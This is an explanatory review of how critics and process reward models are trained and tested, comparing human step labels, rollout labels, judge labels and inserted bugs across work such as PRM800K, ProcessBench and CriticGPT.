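# Synthetic versus human-labelled training data for critics and process reward models

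## What do critics and process reward models learn from, and how are they tested?

Language models solve mathematics problems and write programs in steps, and some of the steps are wrong. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained other language models to find these errors. Developers use these error-finding models to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, or to help people review model output. Training them requires examples in which the mistakes are labelled. Human labels are expensive, so much of the research since 2023 has tried to replace them with machine-generated ones.

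There are three main kinds of error-finder. The first is the critic, which takes a task and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. The best-known example is CriticGPT, which was trained at OpenAI to review code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It quotes passages of the code and comments on each. In one example, a program should open files only inside a certain folder, so it checks whether the file's path begins with the folder's name. CriticGPT points out that a user could get around this check with a symbolic link or a similarly named folder.

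An outcome reward model (ORM) reads a problem and a whole solution and gives one score, an estimate of whether the solution is right. Its training label is usually whether the final answer matches the reference answer, which a program can check. A process reward model (PRM) reads the same text but scores every step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two at DeepMind on grade-school word problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI on harder competition problems and released PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. The two kinds of model are distinguished more by their labels than by their architecture. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues also produced a score after every step, but it estimated whether the final answer would be right,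 while the PRM's score estimated whether the steps so far were correct.

A PRM learns by adjusting its score r for each step towards the label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], summed over the steps. The formula treats true and false labels the same way, so a false label affects the score as strongly as a true one.

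### Why step labels stop at the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires models to identify only the earliest error in a solution, because it is unclear whether the steps after an error should count as correct. In its example, a solution finds x = 2 where the true value is 3, then does faultless algebra with the 2. The later steps make sense in themselves but still belong to a wrong solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by labelling the solution so far instead of the isolated step, because once a solution contains an error, every longer version of it contains that error too.

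Lightman and colleagues also had practical reasons to stop labelling at the first mistake. They wanted a fair comparison with ORMs, and with this rule step labels carry the same information as outcome labels for a sound solution and add only the mistake's location for a flawed one. They also wanted to limit the labelling work. When there is no easily checked final answer, a person who decides that a solution is wrong has already found a mistake in it, so marking the first one adds little work.

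Research groups treat the remaining steps differently. Uesato and colleagues marked all of them incorrect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team deleted them from the training data in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorts them more finely, using a prompted model to separate new mistakes from valid reasoning on an earlier wrong value and from steps that only restate a wrong result.

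The convention suits short solutions that run straight from problem to answer, but it fits badly with newer reasoning models, which write long drafts and go back to correct their own mistakes. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three published PRMs on solutions that all ended in the right answer. The PRMs accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions with no wrong step, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those with a wrong step that was later corrected. Yang and colleagues therefore also label the steps after the first error. They mark a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake, and as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Records of AI agents using tools are hard to label for a similar reason, because an agent may reasonably try something that leads nowhere. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a set of human step labels for such agents, has a neutral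 label for these exploratory steps.

### Four sources of labels, and one wrong step

A human label is a person's verdict on a step or, for critics, a critique that a person wrote or ranked. An inserted error is a mistake that a person, a model or a program deliberately puts into an answer, so its location is known. A rollout label needs a reference answer and a second model, the completer, which writes several continuations from a given step. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the reference answer, and a soft label is the share that do. A judge label is the verdict of a language model prompted to check the step.

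An invented problem shows how these labels can differ. Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5. Mia buys four pens and two notebooks and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? The reference answer is 28 dollars. A model's solution makes its first error at the notebook step. The table shows the labels each source might produce, assuming eight continuations per step. A dash marks a step that gets no label because it comes after the first error.

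| Step in the solution | Human label | Label from an inserted error | Continuations that reach 28 | Soft / hard rollout label | Judge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 | correct | correct | 8 of 8 | 1.00 / 1 | correct |
| 2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 15 | wrong | wrong | 2 of 8 | 0.25 / 1 | wrong |
| 3. Together that is 12 + 15 = 27 | – | – | 0 of 8 | 0.00 / 0 | – |
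| 4. The change is 50 − 27 = 23 | – | – | – | – | – |

The rollout column places the error at step 3 instead of step 2, where it occurs. In two of the eight continuations from step 2, the completer corrected the cost of two notebooks to 10 dollars and reached the right answer, 28. Two successes are enough for a hard label of 1, so a PRM trained on these labels learns that "2 × 5 = 15" is a correct step. Step 3 includes the incorrect 15 in a total, and no continuation from there corrects it, so step 3 is labelled wrong even though its addition is right.

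The opposite failure can also occur. If a weak completer is given a difficult problem, all eight continuations may fail even after a correct first step. The hard label for that step is then 0, so the error appears to be at step 1, and the true mistake later in the solution is lost from the data. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, call the two cases false positives and false negatives. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, define a false positive as a case where the rollouts place the first error after the true one, and a false negative as a case where they place it before. Soft labels keep some of the information that hard labels lose, since they can mark a step as low with a score such as 0.25, but a correct step in a difficult problem can also score 0.25.

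Both failures arise because rollout labels and correctness labels measure different things. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which made rollout labels popular, defined a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A step that says 2 × 5 = 15 is wrong whichever model continues the solution, but its potential to lead to the correct answer depends on that model.

The labels in the other columns also depend on assumptions. The judge in the table is assumed to be attentive; a careless one would accept step 2 and perhaps all four steps. The inserted-error column is for a case in which someone took a correct solution, changed 10 to 15 and carried the change through. The label then needs no checking, as long as the original really was correct and the change made it wrong.

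### Where the error came from and who labelled it

In this example, the flawed solution reads the same whether a model produced the 15 by mistake or a person inserted it, but in real datasets natural and inserted errors usually differ. The phrase "synthetic data" can obscure that difference because people use it for both inserted errors and machine-produced labels. PRM800K contains natural errors, which a model made while trying to answer correctly, with human labels. Math-Shepherd's data also contains natural errors, but with rollout labels. For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors both inserted the bugs and ranked the critiques, so the errors are artificial and the labels are human. A success for CriticGPT is therefore evidence about artificial errors, but provides almost no evidence about artificial labels.

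McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT separately on bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a human rater had already caught. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average, but they did not follow the natural distribution of model errors. The natural bugs were easier to spot, partly because the test set included only bugs that someone had already noticed.

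Many comparisons change both the errors and the labeller. Zhang and colleagues applied rollout labels and judge labels to the same 860,000 solutions, so a difference between the two resulting PRMs comes from the labels. They trained their human-labelled PRM on PRM800K, about 264,000 examples written by a different generator and drawn only from the MATH collection of competition problems. A gap between that PRM and the others therefore combines the effects of human judgment and different solutions. In their smaller experiments, Lightman and colleagues held the solutions fixed and varied only the supervision, but this was feasible only because they used a large PRM in place of human labellers.

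The source of the errors matters in testing too. A model trained on inserted errors has an advantage when the test errors are also inserted, and its score may not carry over to mistakes that models really make. ProcessBench avoids this problem by using only natural errors. It contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step.

### Best-of-N

In a best-of-N test, a generator writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and the tester checks whether the top-scoring solution has the right final answer. A PRM scores each step, so the tester has to combine the step scores into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues took the lowest.

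The result can be compared with a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. The ceiling is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, since a selector can only choose from those solutions. When Zhang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks, majority voting averaged 66.2% and the ceiling was 74.7%, so a reward model could improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points.

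Best-of-N takes little work and measures something developers want, but it checks only the final answer, and a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Open models from 2024 and earlier wrote those solutions, but newer models also reach right answers through wrong steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of these errors were harmless to the conclusion, and only two undermined the argument for it.

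A PRM is right to give a low score to a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, but doing so may lower its best-of-N result. A PRM can also do well on best-of-N while largely ignoring the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of cases, so these PRMs were working much like ORMs.

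### First-error F1

ProcessBench directly tests whether a model can locate the first error in a solution. The model must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Testers can prompt a critic for this number. For a PRM, they set a threshold and take the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold on the easiest part of the test for two of the PRMs they examined, so the choice can affect the result.

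The test yields two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the model names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions for which it raises no alarm. First-error F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Zhang and colleagues report both accuracies for Omni-MATH, which has 759 flawed and 241 sound solutions. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 4.0% on the flawed solutions and 95.0% on the sound ones:

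2 × 4.0 × 95.0 / (4.0 + 95.0) = 760 / 99.0 = 7.7

It located about 30 of the 759 errors. An ordinary average would have given this PRM 49.5, a respectable figure for a model that hardly ever objects to anything. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 29.8% and 86.3%:

2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 5,143.5 / 116.1 = 44.3

That means it located about 226 errors but raised 33 false alarms, compared with 12 for the other PRM. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, and a model that always or never raises an alarm scores zero.

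F1 does not account for how common errors are. If only ten solutions in a thousand were flawed, a PRM with the second pair of accuracies would locate about three of the errors and raise some 136 false alarms, but its F1 would still be 44.3. F1 also gives no credit for near misses, so a model that correctly rejects a solution but marks the error one step too late scores the same on that item as a model that finds no error. Detecting that a solution is flawed and locating the error are different abilities. Without access to the reference answer, the eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested flagged 62% of the flawed physics solutions on average but named the right step in only 26%. The right step is not always obvious either. When the physicists and a separate AI-run review in that study both named a first false step, they chose the same one about half the time.

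ProcessBench also doesn't test how a model judges the steps after the first error, or how well it explains an error. The lack of a test for explanations is a serious gap for critics, because a critic's whole product is its written comment, and first-error F1 scores only the step number. Other benchmarks cover some of what is missing. *GPRM* (November 2026) reports ProcessBench scores but adds PRMBench, which tests whether a model can find all the wrong steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses MR-Ben, whose full version also requires an explanation of the error and a correction. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats picking right answers and detecting wrong steps as separate properties and recommends that researchers report both.

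## How are human step labels made, and how reliable are they?

People who label steps have to be able to follow the mathematics and agree with each other on what counts as a mistake. How a project handles these two requirements affects what a PRM can learn from its labels.

Uesato and colleagues built an early set of step labels at DeepMind. Annotators saw a grade-school problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that contained false information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the entry test, which required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. Four of the 21 later agreed with the other annotators less than 75% of the time, and dropping their work removed 21% of the data. The final training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560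 solutions. The researchers had also wanted annotators to correct each wrong step, but gave this up because they could not describe the task precisely enough and had no easy way to measure agreement.

### How OpenAI built PRM800K

PRM800K has about 80 times as many labels. Its problems come from MATH, and GPT-4 generated the solutions. MATH normally has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, but the OpenAI team moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and kept a random 500 for testing.

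Labellers rated each step +1, 0 or −1. A rating of −1 means the step is wrong, and 0 means it makes no progress but is not wrong. Training an ordinary PRM on the data requires reducing these three ratings to two. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), for example, counts both 0 and +1 as error-free.

One problem in the dataset is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. GPT-4's solution first restates the goal, then proposes factoring both numbers. The labeller gave both steps a 0. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and the labeller gave it −1. The solution continues for many more steps to a wrong final answer, but the labeller stopped at the third. The labeller also rated four alternative third steps from GPT-4, one of which contained the same error.

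OpenAI collected the labels in two phases. In phase 1, labellers often rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and could write a correct step of their own if all the alternatives were wrong. In phase 2, GPT-4 wrote complete solutions in advance. Labellers worked through each one up to the first mistake, and rated alternatives only at that point.

Phase 2 ran in rounds. Before each round, the team used its best PRM so far to score solutions with wrong final answers, and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones. The team reasoned that a PRM gains more from correcting a mistake it has missed than from another example it already scores correctly. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) put the whole collection at about a million labels on 100,000 solutions. The team trained its best reward model on 800,000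 of the labels.

For quality control, every labeller first answered 30 screening questions. Each later round included some solutions that the researchers had already labelled, to compare the labellers' ratings with their own. Labellers could also flag a step they did not know how to rate, report a faulty problem or give up on a solution. However, an ordinary record in the dataset contains only one labeller's ratings, so no second labeller checked it for mistakes.

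### What the labels achieved in 2023

Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM with best-of-N on the 500 held-out problems, using up to 1,860 GPT-4 solutions to each. The PRM's highest-scored solution had the right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. This was strong evidence that step labels could produce a better selector, but the two reward models were trained on differently chosen solutions, so the labels were not the only difference between them.

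The team's smaller experiments give a cleaner comparison. Human labels cost so much that the team "only got one go" at the full process, as Lightman put it, so these experiments used the finished PRM instead of human labellers. Smaller models generated new solutions, the large PRM labelled the steps, and the team trained small reward models on those labels.

Lightman's team compared three kinds of small reward model: a PRM trained on the large PRM's step verdicts, an ordinary ORM trained on final answers, and a stricter ORM for which a solution counted as right only if its answer was correct and the large PRM found no wrong step. The stricter ORM did better than the ordinary one but worse than the PRM. The team concluded that part of the ordinary ORM's disadvantage comes from rewarding bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. They attributed the rest to the extra detail in step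 labels, and thought that much more data might close that remaining gap. They also used the large PRM in place of human labellers to test which solutions are most useful to label, and found that randomly chosen solutions needed about 2.6 times as many labels as convincing wrong-answer solutions to reach the same performance.

These experiments are good evidence for supervising individual steps, but they provide little evidence about whether people have to do the supervising. In that sense, the best-known project on human step labels was also an early success for machine-made labels.

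### How often do experts agree?

ProcessBench gives a better idea of how hard the labelling is, because Zheng and colleagues wanted labels reliable enough for a test. Their annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to complete a tutorial and pass an examination. They were still slower and less accurate when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions.

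Some generators put a paragraph break after every line, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph, so the amount of reasoning in a "step" varied widely. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide all the solutions again into more uniform steps before the experts saw them.

Three experts examined each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three had given the same verdict. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

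| Source of the problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad level) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because the experts had to name the same step, so two experts who both rejected a solution could still disagree. The table also overstates agreement because it leaves out the solutions on which the experts never agreed. Across the whole benchmark, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept, but on only roughly 46% when the discarded solutions are included. Discarding disputed solutions makes the test more dependable, but also easier than a PRM's work in practice, which will include some solutions that experts dispute.

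Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step are especially hard to label. Human labels could also add the most for these solutions, because a program that checks final answers will accept them. Uesato and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed on two sets of solutions. The training solutions came from problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and two annotators gave the same first wrong step 92% of the time. The evaluation solutions all had right answers. Annotators only had to say whether the reasoning was sound throughout, but they agreed less often, 87% of the time.

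The second figure is much weaker than it looks, because nearly all of these solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if each annotator kept the same overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.915 for the training solutions but only 0.34 for the evaluation solutions, where a pₒ of 0.87 implies a pₑ of about 0.80. Uesato and colleagues suggest that flaws can be subtler in solutions with right answers than in those with wrong answers, which usually contain a clear-cut mistake.

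This uncertainty affected their results. Annotators found flawed reasoning in an average of 3.4% of the best model's solutions that reached the right answer. The figure was 0% if both annotators had to object and 6.8% if one objection was enough. Some objections were trivial. One annotator rejected a solution for a blank step before the final answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

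PRM800K mostly avoids the problem because phase 2 concentrated on solutions with wrong answers. That probably made its labels more consistent, but it also means the dataset has relatively few examples of flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer.

### Errors that careful readers miss

Some disagreements come from different ideas of what counts as an error, and better instructions can reduce them. Others arise because one reader missed something. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its 13 judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. In four weeks they graded 5,062 proofs by six language models, marking each one correct or incorrect as a whole, with a written justification. These are not step labels, but the reading involved is similar.

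About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors that one judge had overlooked. Dekoninck and colleagues used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

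This gives p ≈ 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. When one judge misses a subtle gap, the next can easily miss it too, so both agree on a wrong verdict. ProcessBench had a few likely cases. In under 1% of its solutions, the experts found no error even though the final answer did not match the reference. Either they had missed a mistake or the reference was wrong, and the researchers removed these solutions too.

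At a 5% error rate, even a perfect automatic judge would match only about 95% of the labels. GPT-5 matched 89.3% in a test on part of the corpus, about as often as one human judge matched another. Labels of this quality therefore make it hard to show that a newer model is better than the human judges.

There is little evidence on label noise in PRM800K. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate of around 80% accuracy, but its source is a discussion thread on the dataset's code page. The paper compares this figure with the share of whole solutions labelled correctly in its own data. If the 80% also refers to whole solutions, the individual labels could be more accurate than that. For example, if 98% of labels were correct, about 82% of ten-step solutions would have no labelling error (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

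Some researchers now use models to clean the human labels. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* used a reasoning model to recheck steps that PRM800K's labellers had marked wrong and sort the errors into types, then dropped the steps in which the model found no error of any type. This can remove labellers' false alarms, but it can also remove real errors that the model failed to detect. It doesn't catch errors that the labellers missed, because those steps carry a positive label.

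### Labelling harder mathematics

Newer models can write long proofs for Olympiad problems, and labelling these takes far more work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 80 recent competition problems. It has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with 1,860 labelled steps. The project employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed. Grading took an average of 90 minutes per solution and review another 63, for a total of more than 500 hours.

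The rules were also stricter than in the earlier datasets. A step counted as wrong if it used a theorem whose conditions did not hold, concluded an argument that had left out a case, or depended on an earlier error, even if its own logic was sound. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout. These figures would be different under PRM800K's rules, which leave the steps after the first error unlabelled. Anyone who combines the datasets has to account for these different meanings of "wrong".

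Some annotators now use AI when making human labels of this kind. Pandit and colleagues let annotators use language models as aids. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing their judges a list of possible problems written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which they had instructed not to give a verdict. The judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. The lists could also have pulled the judges' verdicts towards the model's, so the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with o4-mini's own before and after the change, and found no significant rise in agreement.

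### Narrow coverage and ageing

PRM800K covers one model's errors in one kind of mathematics, and PRMs trained on it are of limited use elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues tested one on college-level questions in 14 subjects, using majority voting with each solution's vote weighted by its PRM score. This raised accuracy over ordinary majority voting by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, which are also for mathematics, raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points in other subjects, so human labelling does not explain the weak transfer.

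Human step labels also become less useful as models improve. Labellers were already working on PRM800K in January 2023, marking mistakes that GPT-4 made on MATH problems, which are now easy for strong models. An early GPT-4 solution might fail because of a false factorisation, whereas a newer model's proof is more likely to fail because of an unjustified claim. The labels were still useful at the end of 2024, when a PRM trained on PRM800K did better on ProcessBench than the published PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested, even though twelve other models had written the solutions.

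Hard2Verify suggests how large the effect of newer material can be. A 72-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team had a first-error F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where it accepted 90% of the correct steps and caught 22% of the wrong ones. This result is indirect evidence about human labels, because the Qwen team trained the PRM on machine-made labels. The drop also reflects several differences between the benchmarks, since Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions that are mostly proofs, and stricter grading. Still, the result shows that a PRM can do well on the errors of one generation of models and miss most of the errors made by the next.

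Labels from any source can go out of date in this way, but machine-made labels are easier to replace. When a developer adopts a new generator, a program can label the new solutions with the same method as before, while human labelling requires people to read them. Hard2Verify has the same problem, because its solutions come from 2025 models and the physics study described earlier was already testing their successors in 2026.

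Fresh human labels can still be very effective. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters, using some of their human verdicts on proofs as the reward. Its accuracy in judging proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 85.4%. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs, which favoured the trained model. The model also improved on proofs from elsewhere, but by less.

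## Do critics trained on bugs inserted by people catch bugs that models make?

Critics have to describe errors in words, so a verdict on each step is not enough to train them. People can write critiques for a model to imitate or rank critiques that models have written, but both require knowing what is wrong with the answer, and often nobody does. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert bugs into the answers used to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT also found bugs that ChatGPT had made by accident, but it improved more on the inserted bugs.

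### Critics that imitate people

CriticGPT's direct forerunner learned to write critiques from human-written examples, which pointed out errors that models had made naturally. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had models summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and had labellers point out flaws. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique noted that the setting was a video game. The training data included 15,277 critiques of such summaries.

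Labellers who saw eight of these critiques listed about 50% more flaws in a summary than labellers who saw none. To check that the extra flaws were real, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw that its writer described. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The researchers were therefore using inserted errors for testing two years before CriticGPT was trained on them.

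People still found the critic's critiques helpful much less often than human ones. Saunders and colleagues also noted that a model trained by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. Having labellers rank critiques instead of writing them could remove that limit, but the rankings were noisy. Two people comparing the same critiques agreed only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and for summaries there was no objective standard to settle their disagreements.

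*Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's critic of the same name, which is separate from Math-Shepherd and was trained on two kinds of human critique. The researchers hired expert reviewers to critique answers to questions from ten datasets. The reviewers were given the correct answers, and 1,317 of their critiques went into the training data. The rest of the roughly 8,000 training examples used replies to answers on Stack Exchange and Reddit as critiques. The researchers filtered these replies by votes, for instance keeping a reply that called an answer wrong only if it scored higher than the answer.

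The forum replies were more diverse and informative than the experts' critiques, but also less formal. One reply tells the answerer "You are obviously wrong". The Meta team trained versions of Shepherd on all the forum data plus about 100, 600 or 1,300 expert critiques, and the critic improved each time. This is weak evidence that expert critiques are better than forum replies, because the test had only 52 questions, GPT-4 did the judging, and the team did not train a version with the same number of extra forum replies instead.

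Shepherd also provides an early comparison between human and synthetic critiques. SelFee, another critic, started from the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained on 178,000 examples generated by ChatGPT. In human comparisons, Shepherd had a win rate of 59.7% against SelFee with less than a twentieth of the data. SelFee's data also taught it to revise answers and covered different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using human critiques. Shepherd tied with ChatGPT itself, with a win rate of 49.6%. It wrote more critiques with very useful suggestions than ChatGPT did, but it was more often wrong about whether the answer was correct.

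### How OpenAI's contractors made the bugs

For CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just caught it in code review. They were also given an existing critic and told to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. The team replaced the critic with a newer one twice, so many of the later bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

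The contractor who had inserted the bug then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including:

- whether it mentioned the inserted bug
- whether it missed any other serious problem
- whether it contained a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint
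- whether it contained a made-up problem
- how good it was overall.

The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Human-written critiques were among those ranked, but CriticGPT did not have to imitate them.

The training data therefore combines artificial errors with human labels. An inserted error could be enough to label a line of code as wrong, but a person still has to rank two critiques that both mention that line and decide how much to penalize a false complaint.

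After training, the team added a search procedure. The critic has to begin each comment by quoting a passage of the code. It writes four possible continuations, the reward model keeps the best two, and the process repeats for four rounds. This produces 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

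A larger length bonus gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones. The CriticGPT results below include this search unless noted otherwise.

### Why a known bug makes ranking easier

Someone ranking critiques of ordinary code can be influenced by the critiques' style, struggle to check an obscure claim, or overlook a serious bug that all of them missed. Much of the code also has no serious bug. Contractors who inserted a bug themselves can at least tell which critiques mention it. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives this as the reason for having the same person insert the bug and compare the critiques.

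Agreement between the contractors who rated critiques supports this reasoning. They agreed more on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was a poorly rated ChatGPT answer with no bug description. They agreed much more when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it.

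However, the inserted bugs came with descriptions and were more severe on average than natural bugs. Their severity may have made the better critique more obvious. Natural bugs can have descriptions too. In the test on natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues used cases in which an earlier rater had clearly described the problem, and showed that description to the people comparing critiques. Inserting bugs may therefore help mainly because it reliably produces a good description, since the person who inserted the bug doesn't have to find it first.

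### Results on inserted bugs

Inserted bugs would be a poor test if they had an obvious giveaway, such as an odd style of editing. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered. Small models struggled and larger ones did better, which suggests the bugs had no trivial giveaway. CriticGPT's written critiques also found bugs that the classifiers missed. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

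Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers were contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per critique. The researchers thought these reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular code libraries or because the bugs were hard. They added that some people could surely do better than the models.

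CriticGPT was clearly better than ChatGPT on these bugs. A rough extrapolation suggests that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many as CriticGPT did even without the search. The comparison gives CriticGPT an advantage, though, because contractors made the test bugs in the same way as most of its training bugs.

### Results on natural bugs

On bugs that ChatGPT had made, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The preference over human critiques was 80% on inserted bugs. Human reviewers did better on the natural bugs, which were easier for people to spot, so the smaller preference does not mean that CriticGPT's critiques got worse.

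The 62.7% figure compares two systems that differ in more than their training data. Production ChatGPT had more training, and CriticGPT had the search. For a fairer comparison, the team trained another version of ChatGPT on part of its usual data, with about as much training as CriticGPT. Even without the search, CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques of natural bugs than this version, with fewer false or trivial complaints. This is good evidence that the critique data, most of it about inserted bugs, also helped with natural ones.

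In the most direct test, the researchers trained critics without the inserted bugs, using only rankings for unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspected that raters' disagreements about unmodified code had produced a poor reward model. If so, the inserted bugs helped by making the rankings more reliable, not by resembling ChatGPT's own mistakes.

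However, GPT-4 did the scoring, and the team did not follow up with human ratings. Most of the original training data came from altered code, so the critics trained without that code may also have had much less data. The experiment lacked a critic trained on natural bugs with good descriptions, which would have shown whether the bugs have to be inserted.

Without the search, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than those of production ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to more cautious critiques and partly to less training compute. The ranking process may also have contributed, because contractors mostly ranked critiques by how well they dealt with the kinds of bugs people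 chose to insert, so training rewarded CriticGPT less for reporting other kinds.

The search partly made up for this by producing longer critiques, and it improved results on both inserted and natural bugs. Other critics have also had trouble with unfamiliar errors. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), training a critic on synthetic errors made it worse at finding real errors in answers from a different kind of model.

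### Made-up bugs

Raters' preferences measure accuracy only indirectly. CriticGPT made up bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than human reviewers did. The raters still preferred its critiques to human ones, perhaps because they valued its greater thoroughness. They had a description of one bug in the code but had to judge any other complaint for themselves.

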